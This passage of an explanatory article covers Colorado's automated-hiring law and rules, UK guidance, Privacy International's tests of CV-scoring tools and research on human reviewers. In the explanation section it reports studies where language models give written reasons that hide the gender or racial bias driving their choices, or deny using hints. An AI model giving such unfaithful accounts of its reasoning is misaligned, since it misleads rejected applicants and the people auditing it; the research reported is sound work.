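The criteria for meaningful involvement are also still in draft. The ICO's consultation, announced in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), closed on 29 May, but on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Courts will have to take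 the code into account, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains, but they need not follow the guidance. Ministers could define meaningful human involvement sooner, because the Act lets them do so through regulations that Parliament approves.

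## Colorado: telling rejected applicants and reviewing the decision

British employers must give a rejected applicant an explanation and a review only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives applicants similar rights if software influenced the decision, even when a person made it. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit is holding up its enforcement.

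### From preventing discrimination to informing applicants

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) explains that the law required organisations using AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor's signature on 14 May.

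The new act drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on notices and individual rights. The tool described earlier passed 7% of men and 3% of women. Under the new act, each woman it rejected would get a notice about her own application, but none of the notices would have to mention the gap.

If an applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the act requires the court to divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to what each did. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, marketed or configured it. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Mobley had to persuade a federal judge that Workday was the employers' agent, whereas someone suing under Colorado law could cite a statute that lists vendors among those who may be liable.

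Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado, unlike California, covers employers of any size and includes nonprofits. The act protects applicants who live in Colorado, as well as people living elsewhere if a business operating in Colorado considers them for an opportunity there. It applies only to jobs that could make the applicant an employee, so it doesn't cover freelance contracts.

### When software "materially influences" a rejection

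The act applies when a tool's output *materially influences* a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

If the payroll employer's five-year rule rejects Ines, the rule has clearly affected the outcome. The act covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output such as a classification, with or without machine learning, so it seems to include the knockout questions that New York City's law and the UK regulator leave out. An employer might claim the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks", but it covers only tasks that don't produce a prediction or inference about someone and don't materially influence the decision.

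Two other exemptions matter more. The act treats the "communication of decisions" as routine, so if a recruiter decides unaided, software can write the rejection email without triggering any of the duties. The act also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. If software condenses Ines's CV to five lines, leaving out her first payroll job, and the recruiter rejects her after reading the summary, the employer might owe her no notice. She could argue that the summary's "three years of payroll experience" is an inference about her, which would bring the tool back under the act if the inference materially influenced the result.

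If the recruiter stops reading before she reaches Ines's application, which was graded C, the ranking has kept it from her and both parts of the test are met. The hard cases are among the 50 people whose applications she read while seeing their grades, because even she may not know how much the grades influenced her.

The attorney general's office adopted rules on this on 19 November 2026. They were not yet final in early December, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter that quotes them at length. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption, but it needs evidence that:

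- the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information besides the output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority and the expertise to make her own assessment.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

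The payroll employer could probably rebut the presumption for applicants whose applications the recruiter read and rejected, if she kept notes and spent her usual five minutes on each. Its case would be strongest for an applicant with an A whom she rejected, because that decision went against the grade. If she spent only twenty seconds on each application, the employer would have trouble showing that she had enough time.

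The employer has no such evidence for the other 950. It would gain little by arguing that the presumption does not apply to Ines because nobody looked at her C. The presumption is only a way to establish influence when a person also took part, and in her case the ranking itself satisfies the statute.

The presumption settles only whether the act covers a decision. It does not imply discrimination or any other wrong.

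### What the employer must tell her

The employer must give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses the tool before doing so. A prominent public notice linked near the application form is enough. This resembles New York City's careers-page notice, but Colorado doesn't require a ten-day wait.

The employer must send a rejected applicant an adverse-outcome notice within 30 days after the decision. The notice must describe in plain language the decision and the role the tool played, explain her rights to correction and review, and give her a simple way to request more information. It doesn't have to be in the rejection email, so the employer could send a standard rejection at once and the notice four weeks later.

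If a rejected applicant asks for more information, the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer. Under the act, the applicant can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The employer has to pass on only what it has received from the vendor, but vendors must supply what employers reasonably need for these notices. Either may withhold trade secrets if it discloses that it is withholding them.

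These details would have helped Kistler, who could not see whether Eightfold's score drew on anything besides her application.

The act does not clearly require the employer to explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raised this gap with the attorney general in October. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill points out that an applicant who hears only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the criterion was twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also separates the factors behind a score from the employer's reasons for acting on it. Ines got a C because she has three years of experience, but the employer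 rejected her because it read only 50 applications.

According to Fisher Phillips, an employer that could not explain how the AI had influenced the decision would have failed the disclosure duty under the August version, an early draft of the rules.

### A rejection email that would comply

One email can announce the rejection and do the work of the notice. For Ines, with an invented product and vendor, it might read:

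> **Your application for payroll administrator**
>
> Dear Ines,
>
> We have decided not to take your application further.
>
> Software played a part in this decision. It compared your CV with the job description and gave you a C. We ranked 1,000 applications by grade and a recruiter read the top 50, but nobody read yours.
>
> The software recorded three years of payroll work. We asked for five, and this lowered your grade more than anything else.
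>
> You can see the data we used and correct any errors on this page: (link).
>
> You can use the same page to ask for a person to reconsider your application. The reviewer will read your CV and anything you add, without help from AI, and can change the decision. We will confirm your request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.
>
> The software is CVGrade 4.2, made by Example Systems. It used your CV and your answers on our form. If you ask for more information about it on the same page, we will reply within 15 days.

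The employer could use a template and fill in only the grade, the recorded experience and the main reason from its files. For an applicant rejected under the five-year rule, the second paragraph would say that she entered four years of experience and that the software rejects everyone with fewer than five.

The paragraph about three years goes furthest beyond the wording of the act. It is also the most useful to Ines, because it shows her that the software misread her dates. Employers may be more reluctant to include "Nobody read yours". They would be more comfortable with "Software assisted our recruitment team", but that misdescribes the tool's role, because the team did no work on her application for the software to assist.

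### Correcting a fact and asking for a person

Ines can have personal data corrected if it is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate, but this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. She can therefore correct the software's record of three years, which is a factual error, but not her score of C. To have the employer reconsider her, she must also ask for review.

For *meaningful human review*, the act requires the employer to designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. For Ines, the primary evidence is her CV and form, so rereading the grade report would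 not be enough.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The reviewer may see the original grade, because she has to understand what produced it, but she apparently cannot have a chatbot summarise the CV or draft her conclusion. This prevents one model from checking another. An applicant can still have AI write a persuasive request in seconds, while the employer needs a person to spend time answering it. The experiments with recruiters test whether reviewers correct a grade they have seen.

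The job can be filled before these steps are finished. If the employer sends the notice on day 30, Ines asks for review the same day and the reviewer takes the full 45 days, she gets an answer 75 days after her rejection. If she first asks for more information and waits 15 days for it, she gets the answer after 90 days. The act does not require the employer to keep the job open during this time. Thornhill asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

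Colorado gives her no opt-out, not even a limited one like California's.

### What is "commercially reasonable"?

The employer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The phrase applies only to review, not to the notice or the correction of data, and the act does not define it. A law firm commentary linked by Staney describes the adopted rules as a roadmap on this point, but each employer will still have to apply them to its own numbers.

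If 10% of the 950 rejected payroll applicants asked for review and each review took ten minutes, the 95 reviews would take about 16 hours. Both assumptions could be far off. Requests were rare at the employers the ICO contacted, but few of those employers had a process for them. The reviewer can read the CV, check it against what the software recorded and write a note in ten minutes. She might need thirty if she also has to compare Ines with the people on the shortlist, which is hard to avoid when the question is whether Ines belonged in the top 50.

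Without the tool, someone would have spent about 79 hours reading those 950 applications at five minutes each. The percentages below show how much of the 79 hours saved the employer would lose.

| Share of rejected applicants who ask | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (19 people) | 1.6 hours (2%) | 3.2 hours (4%) | 9.5 hours (12%) |
| 10% (95 people) | 7.9 hours (10%) | 15.8 hours (20%) | 47.5 hours (60%) |
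| 50% (475 people) | 39.6 hours (50%) | 79.2 hours (100%) | 237.5 hours (300%) |

The share of saved time that reviews use up equals the request rate multiplied by the minutes per review, divided by the five minutes that an ordinary reading takes. The number of applications doesn't affect this share. An employer with 10,000 applicants would face ten times as many requests as one with 1,000, but its tool would also have saved ten times as many hours. Having many applications is therefore a weak reason to refuse review, unless the employer can show that its applicants also request review more often or that their cases take longer.

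If review uses up 20% of what the employer gained from automation, it seems reasonable, because the employer keeps the other four-fifths. At 300%, the employer would have done better to read every application in the first place. A small firm has a stronger case against review than the percentages suggest, because 16 hours is two working days and the firm may have only one person who can do the work.

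An employer could also compare the time spent on reviews with the number of mistakes they find. The fairly good tool wrongly screened out ten people, in the sense that unqualified applicants took their places. If the 95 people who asked for review were a random sample of the 950, they would include about one of those ten, so the employer would spend 16 hours to find one such mistake. But people who can see the recorded facts would not ask at random. Someone whose email correctly lists three years of experience has less reason to object than Ines, and a reviewer can check a disputed date quickly. A specific reason in the email could therefore make reviews quicker and more likely to find mistakes, although it might also prompt arguments from people who disagree with the five-year requirement itself.

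"To the extent" suggests a matter of degree. An employer that receives 475 requests and cannot spare 79 hours should presumably still do some of the work, and refusing everyone would be harder to defend. It could, for instance, check every claim of a factual error and fully reread only the applications where a correction might change the result.

The weakest point is timing, because an employer that has already hired someone could argue that reconsidering the other applicants serves no commercial purpose. If regulators accepted this argument, an employer could avoid most reviews by filling the job before sending the notices, and the 30-day limit will often allow enough time to do so. The reviewer could still consider Ines for the next payroll vacancy, but the act does not mention future vacancies.

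### Businesses wanted less, advocates wanted more

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected throughout the rulemaking. In July it warned that the act could cover a very broad range of ordinary business activity because its definitions are broader than California's (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, made a similar comparison in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026). California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's can apply when a person merely takes a score into account.

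The law's coverage is broad, and the presumption makes it broader. A manager who interviews everyone and only glances at the scores must be ready to prove that she assessed the applicants herself. But coverage requires little of such an employer. It must send some notices and, if an applicant asks, take a fresh look at an application it already knows well. California's threshold is easier on employers but doesn't help an applicant whose reviewer read the CV and was swayed by a mistaken score.

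By October the argument was mostly about time and proof. In Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the Chamber acknowledged that the office had made constructive revisions, but it asked for four further changes:

- duties that begin at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged dates;
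- a published estimate of what compliance would cost;
- a presumption of influence no wider than the statute;
- a rule that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures and not isolated errors.

Its proposal for staged dates would have brought in first the highest-impact duties, such as human review. Technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

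The request for a cost estimate is reasonable because the burden in the payroll example ranges from under two hours to nearly 240, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured for Colorado's employers. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office did invite requests for a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

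By contrast, three advocacy groups urged stronger rules: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. An EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on 26 October. In a separate comment, Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision, timely access to the supporting information, reviewers who could change the result, and records made at the time of what a human decision-maker considered.

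The adopted rules kept the presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes an August draft with two alternative standards for how hard the presumption would be to rebut. According to Fisher Phillips, that draft included a condition that the output be consistent with the final decision. The adopted rules instead allow the employer to use a decision against the output as evidence in rebuttal, so the employer has to prove it. The Chamber also did not get the twelve months it wanted, as the law still takes effect on 1 January 2027.

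Thornhill got part of what the comment asked for. The act already required reviewers to have the authority to change a decision. The rules on rebuttal now give employers a reason to record what their decision-makers read and how long they spent. But an employer that accepts that the act applies can send the notice without keeping those records.

### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If Ines gets no notice, or the employer ignores her request for review, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the employer under the act. She keeps her existing rights, including the right to sue for discrimination, and complying with the act is no defence to such a suit.

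If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030, and it does not protect companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly. The Chamber's worry about "repeated" violations makes sense, because an employer that forgets to attach the notice to one batch of 950 rejections has made one mistake that might count as 950 violations.

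In practice, employers may feel more pressure to comply from their own lawyers than from the state. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time post, or roughly 830 working hours a year, to cover hiring, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The attorney general has said that the office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, a promise that Crenshaw's comment calls non-binding.

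Applicants should at least find violations easier to spot than in New York City. If an employer states on its careers page that software ranks applications but doesn't mention this in Ines's rejection, she has something definite to report after 30 days. The employer might answer that the tool did not influence her case, but employers must keep records for three years that could support or contradict this. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many chances to fix violations it has offered.

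Staney reported on 3 December that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case, and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) also described it as suspended. The order pausing enforcement came 17 days before the governor signed the new act, so its effect on that act is open to argument. KPA, a compliance company, wrote that replacing the 2024 law had overtaken the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. It also mentioned a complaint by the US Justice Department. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case might still delay the new act.

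If the hold lasts into January, employers will have a duty to send notices, but nobody will be able to enforce it. That would give the Chamber's members some of the extra time they asked for. Ines could apply on 4 January, receive a two-line refusal and have no way to make the employer tell her more. If the court later lifts the hold, the terms of its order may determine whether the attorney general can act on her rejection.

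## Privacy International's test of CV scoring: can a rejection be explained?

In the sample Colorado email, the employer told Ines that her three years of payroll work had lowered her grade more than anything else. That explanation helps her only if it is true, and the employer would have to get it from the screening tool. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, tested two such tools, Manatal and Talenteria, to find out whether they score the same CV consistently and how well they explain the result. It published its findings in *Humanless Resources?* on 9 July 2026.

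### Ten copies of one CV

Two Privacy International staff members acted as applicants in January and February 2026, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical adverts for each job. Each applicant then sent the same CV to all ten.

Talenteria, which scores out of ten, gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Its scores also varied when the researchers sent ten copies of a CV to a single advert. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match.

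Privacy International then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten legal officer applications fell below that line, so the same CV would have led to eight interviews and two rejections. But the software did not apply the cut-off properly. It left those two applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. Every technologist application scored below 6, but the software rejected only two of them. Both had scored 2.83, but so had others that it did not reject.

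Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. The applicants gave identical scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

The test covered two applicants, two jobs and two free trials, so it shows that such scores can vary, but not how much they vary across the industry.

### CVs written by ChatGPT

The researchers also tried CVs written by ChatGPT. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), each applicant listed their previous jobs, pasted in the whole advert and asked for a CV based on it. The results had obvious gaps, such as a placeholder for "degree, subject, institution" where the technologist's education should have been, but they still scored higher. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV scored at least 4.4, while the human-written one scored at most 3.3. On Manatal, the ChatGPT version scored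 between 55% and 78%, against the usual 28%.

This doesn't establish that the software prefers AI writing, because the ChatGPT CVs repeated words from the advert while the human-written ones only listed education and jobs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) better separated the effect of AI writing from that of content. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, had language models rewrite them, and controlled for the quality of the content. Most models still preferred their own versions to the human ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple fixes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

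### What the companies said

Manatal did not reply to Privacy International. Talenteria (2026) replied that the researchers had used a free trial and that its product had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5. It accepted that scores "may involve some variability" but pointed out that human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Recruiters can now override a score, which they could not do during the test, and the software now takes its criteria from the job description instead of broad headings such as "skills".

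The new version may well be more consistent, but Talenteria gave no figures. It also said it releases a new version about once a month, so two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may be scored by different versions.

### Four things an employer might call an explanation

Both platforms wrote a short summary of each applicant. One Talenteria summary gave the legal officer 7 out of 10 and listed less than three years of relevant experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score". A recruiter could pass this on as the reason for the score, but it does not show how the software got from the CV to a 7, or why another copy of the same CV got 5.5. The wording of the summaries also varied between identical applications.

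Ines might receive any of four things under the name of an explanation:

| What the employer sends | How to produce it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the tool: "Our software compares CVs with the job description." | The vendor writes it once for everybody | The tool works differently, or has changed |
| The main factors: "Your experience lowered your score most." | Read them off the formula, or estimate them by changing one fact at a time | It leaves out something that affected the score, or names something that did not |
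| A counterfactual: "With a payroll certificate, you would have had a B." | Edit the application and run the tool again | The edited application would also have failed |
| A written reason: "Your profile lacks depth in payroll." | Ask a language model for a sentence | The sentence misstates the CV, or has little to do with what produced the score |

The *AI Transparency Statement* from PageUp, another vendor, is careful but can still mislead. It says that a language model matches the applicant's skills to the job's and that a fixed formula then computes the score. It calls the scoring "consistent and repeatable across all candidates", but also warns that language models can produce variable results. If the model finds five skills in Ines's CV on one run and six on the next, the formula will give her two different scores.

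*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations, such as main factors or written reasons. An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. An explanation with neither fault is *faithful*.

### A counterfactual with numbers

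Suppose the payroll tool scores applications out of 100. Each full year of payroll work adds 10 points, up to five years, and a payroll certificate adds 18. Each of the eight skills listed in the advert adds 4 if the software finds it in the CV. A score of 65 gets a B, and for now the recruiter reads every application with a B or better.

The software recorded three years, no certificate and five skills for Ines, so her score is (3 × 10) + 0 + (5 × 4) = 50. She needs 15 more points.

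| Change to the application | New score | Would she get a B? |
|---|---|---|
| One more year | 60 | No |
| All three missing skills | 62 | No |
| One more year and one more skill | 64 | No |
| A certificate | 68 | Yes |
| One more year and two more skills | 68 | Yes |
| Two more years | 70 | Yes |

The certificate is the smallest change that works, if "smallest" means the fewest points from a single new fact. But her recorded experience lowered her score most, by 20 points, compared with 18 for the certificate and 12 for the skills. An email that named only the smallest change would lead her to take a course she doesn't need. She already has five years of experience, so the easiest change is to correct the dates. An employer would do better to list several changes, along with the facts the software recorded.

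Most screening tools have no formula this simple, but anyone who can run the tool can edit an application and see whether the result changes. Asking a language model to predict the result is much less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models guess someone's income bracket and then alter the person's age or education so that the guess would change. The alterations worked 97% of the time but were usually far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 36% worked. Newer models may do better, but an employer that can run the tool again doesn't need their predictions.

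### When the same CV gets different scores

Talenteria's scores for one CV spanned 1.73 points out of ten, or about 17 on the payroll tool's scale. If the payroll tool's result could land anywhere within 9 points of the formula's answer, with equal probability, Ines would score between 59 and 77 with a certificate. A third of that range is below 65, so she could pay for the course as advised and still get a C one time in three. To be certain of a B, she would need 74 from the formula, which would take two more years and one more skill.

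Because the tool can score identical applications differently, an accurate counterfactual explanation could give an applicant only the odds that a change would have led to a pass. Two of the legal officer applications scored below 6 while eight identical ones passed, so those two might have passed without any changes. An employer could detect this variation by scoring each application several times, and using the average would also make the scores steadier.

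A new model can make the advice out of date. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three language models disagreed about the final judgment on 39% of the CVs they assessed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models score 210 CVs, 20 times each. The cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no recommendations ranged from 53 to 73. Ines's score of 65 would pass under the model with the lowest cut-off and fail under the model with the highest.

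### When there are only fifty places

The payroll recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, not every one with a B, so the cut-off is whatever the fiftieth applicant scored. If that was 65, Ines would have made the shortlist with 68, provided everyone else's application stayed the same. That explanation of her rejection is sound, but it may be poor advice for her next application.

Suppose the employer advertises the same job again a year later. Sixty rejected applicants have followed the advice in their rejection emails and now score 68. The 50 people from the original shortlist also reapply, 30 with scores above 68 and 20 with scores from 65 to 67. The 30 highest scorers are shortlisted again, which leaves 20 places for the 60 who improved, so each of them has a one-in-three chance. The 20 people who scored 65 to 67 lose their places. The cut-off has risen to 68, although the formula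 has not changed.

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) proposes working out in advance how far the advice itself will raise the cut-off. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, advice that allowed for this worked more often than advice based on the old cut-off, though people had to make larger changes. The method can also leave some rejected people without advice because too many others would be following it. That may spare them wasted effort, but it is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation for everyone. In *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, Yang and Zhu (2026) add that the people selected first set the standard that everyone else tries to meet, which in their model widens the initial gaps.

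Some tools compare applicants directly, and the order of the CVs can affect the result. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two CVs at a time, all four picked the stronger CV more often if it came second. When the stronger CV came first, two of the models picked the weaker one more often than the stronger one. So a true counterfactual might be "you would have been picked if the software had read your CV after the other one", which no applicant can act on.

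### Auditing decisions one at a time

The same technique can look for discrimination. A bias audit might show that the payroll tool passed 7% of men and 3% of women, but not which women lost out because of their sex. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision as follows:

1. Score the application as it stands.
2. Change the applicant's sex, race and age group, and any close proxies for them, to those of the favoured group. Leave the qualifications alone.
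3. Score it again. The difference is the number of points those traits added or took away.
4. If the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off, send the case to a person for review.

Barach had no access to a commercial tool, so he trained simple scoring models on two public datasets, neither of which contains job applications. One consists of US census records, and he treated an income above $50,000 as the equivalent of passing the screen. The other comes from criminal justice.

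In the census data, 0.9% of the decisions were rejections that became passes when the traits changed. Barach ranked all decisions by how far the score moved, and the top 5% contained 55% of these rejections. When he selected 5% of decisions by group membership instead, he found only 6% of them. Given a random decision that changed with the traits and a random one that did not, his ranking placed the changed one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for group membership.

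These results are less impressive than they look because the audit's ranking and its definition of a changed decision come from the same two scores. Anyone who has both scores can list the people harmed. The method's main advantage is that it needs only two runs of the tool and no knowledge of how the tool works.

The audit also finds only the effects of details that the auditor thinks to change. Correcting every flagged decision raised the women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, but it stayed well below the four-fifths mark because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. With a tool as variable as Talenteria's, some applicants would cross the cut-off by chance, so the auditor would need to run each version several times. The audit would not reveal Ines's misread dates, because both versions of her application would contain the same error.

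A list of factors can be wrong even when the counterfactual is right. In one of Barach's cases, a person scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the favoured traits, about 38 points more. The listed reasons (sex, age and race) add up to only 21.5 points because they come from a simpler model that Barach fitted to imitate the real one.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A written reason is the easiest explanation to produce, and it can sound convincing whether or not it is true. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which GPT-3.5, an older model, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It favoured the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it favoured the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender. In their own quiz experiments,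 Luo and colleagues found that two small recent models changed their answers because of a hint in the question but disclosed this only 22% and 12% of the time.

Larger models have shown the same fault in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, and nothing in the models' written reasoning revealed it.

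The reason given for a rejection can also misdescribe the application. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and list what the rejected answer's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were about information that the profile did contain. In some runs, but not all, adding a fact that was missing changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Roy and colleagues found that models given CVs detected a missing required qualification between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model.

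Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of such reasons in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on cases from health, business and ethics. Other models predicted how each one would judge a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy, so they contained real information. But 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. If the same rates applied to the payroll job, about 48 to 143 of the 950 rejection emails would be badly misleading, and the applicants could not tell which.

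Applicants who receive the same decision can also receive unequal explanations, which an audit of selection rates would miss. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the software rejects two equally qualified people. One learns what experience to gain before reapplying, while the other gets a single curt sentence.

Human recruiters may be less able to explain their reasoning than Privacy International argues. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers asked people to pick a face, then handed them a photograph of a different one as if it were the one they had picked. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had not made. With software, an employer can test a stated reason for a rejection by changing the CV and running it again, which is hard to do with a recruiter who remembers the original.

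Luo and colleagues suggest basing the decision only on the factors its explanation mentions. After the first model decides and explains its decision, a second model deletes everything else from the input, and the first model decides again. In the nursing example, this removes gender. The method addresses factors the explanation left out, but the explanation can still falsely claim that a factor mattered. It also depends on the second model deleting the right things.

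### Gaming, trade secrets and legal risk

Keeping the scoring secret does little to stop applicants from gaming it, because anyone can guess that matching the advert helps, and it puts people who write plain, honest CVs at a disadvantage. If Ines learns that each skill earns four points, she can add three more to her CV whether she has them or not. But the applicants in Privacy International's test raised their scores by pasting the advert into ChatGPT, and nobody had explained the scoring to them. Talenteria itself acknowledged that a CV tailored to the advert's wording "may appear more aligned".

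Some explanations would help applicants cheat more than others. If Ines were told "We recorded three years and asked for five", she could exploit that only by lying about her dates, which a reference could expose. Employers have a better case for withholding how many points the tool gives particular words, but a tool that applicants can fool by adding a few words needs fixing anyway.

A single counterfactual gives away little of a vendor's trade secrets, because it reveals only one combination of facts that would have passed, and the employer can find it without seeing inside the model. A competitor who collected enough of the payroll employer's emails could work out the 10, 18 and 4 points, but a large language model would be much harder to copy this way. In the EU, a regulator or court can decide how much the vendor has to disclose.

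Privacy International notes that answering an applicant's questions could expose employers to legal risk by revealing that they relied on inconsistent scores. That risk comes from the scoring, and an employer that tests its explanations will find the problem before an applicant does. An employer that sends an untested reason also risks giving the applicant written evidence of a mistake, for example if the email says that Ines lacks a certificate listed on her CV.

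An employer can limit this risk by sending facts from its records and counterfactuals it has actually run. One of Talenteria's explanations did contain enough detail to expose a bad decision. A knockout question asked which programming languages the technologist knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and Javascript. The technologist listed three of the five, plus Rust and SQL. The software marked the answer "No match", explaining that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. Anyone who hires programmers could see that the software had penalized extra knowledge.

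## Do human reviewers correct the software? Experiments with recruiters' decisions

An explanation can expose a mistake, as it did with the technologist's programming languages, but someone still has to correct it. European law, Colorado law and sometimes California law give that job to a human reviewer. The reviewer is useful only if she sometimes disagrees with the software, and does so when it is wrong.

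Researchers who study human oversight have long doubted that reviewers correct the software. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that requiring it can make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments on public-sector decisions in which people tended to follow an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched stereotypes they already held. In an experiment Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova published in 2024, participants were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, but they were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

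None of that work was about recruiters. Newer experiments are about hiring, but most test human involvement in the original decision, so they provide only indirect evidence about human review of rejections.

### Choosing three candidates out of five

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates to interview with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. The participants came from an online panel and did not need hiring experience.

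Each participant did four rounds. In each round they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three candidates. Two of the candidates were white men. Two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was unqualified, with a CV written for a different job. Names and memberships of student and heritage societies indicated race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

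The first round had no recommendations, and the other three came in random order. Neutral advice recommended one man from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates' CVs and copied that rate, or reversed it. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper. For the well-paid jobs, the results were:

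| Recommendations | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

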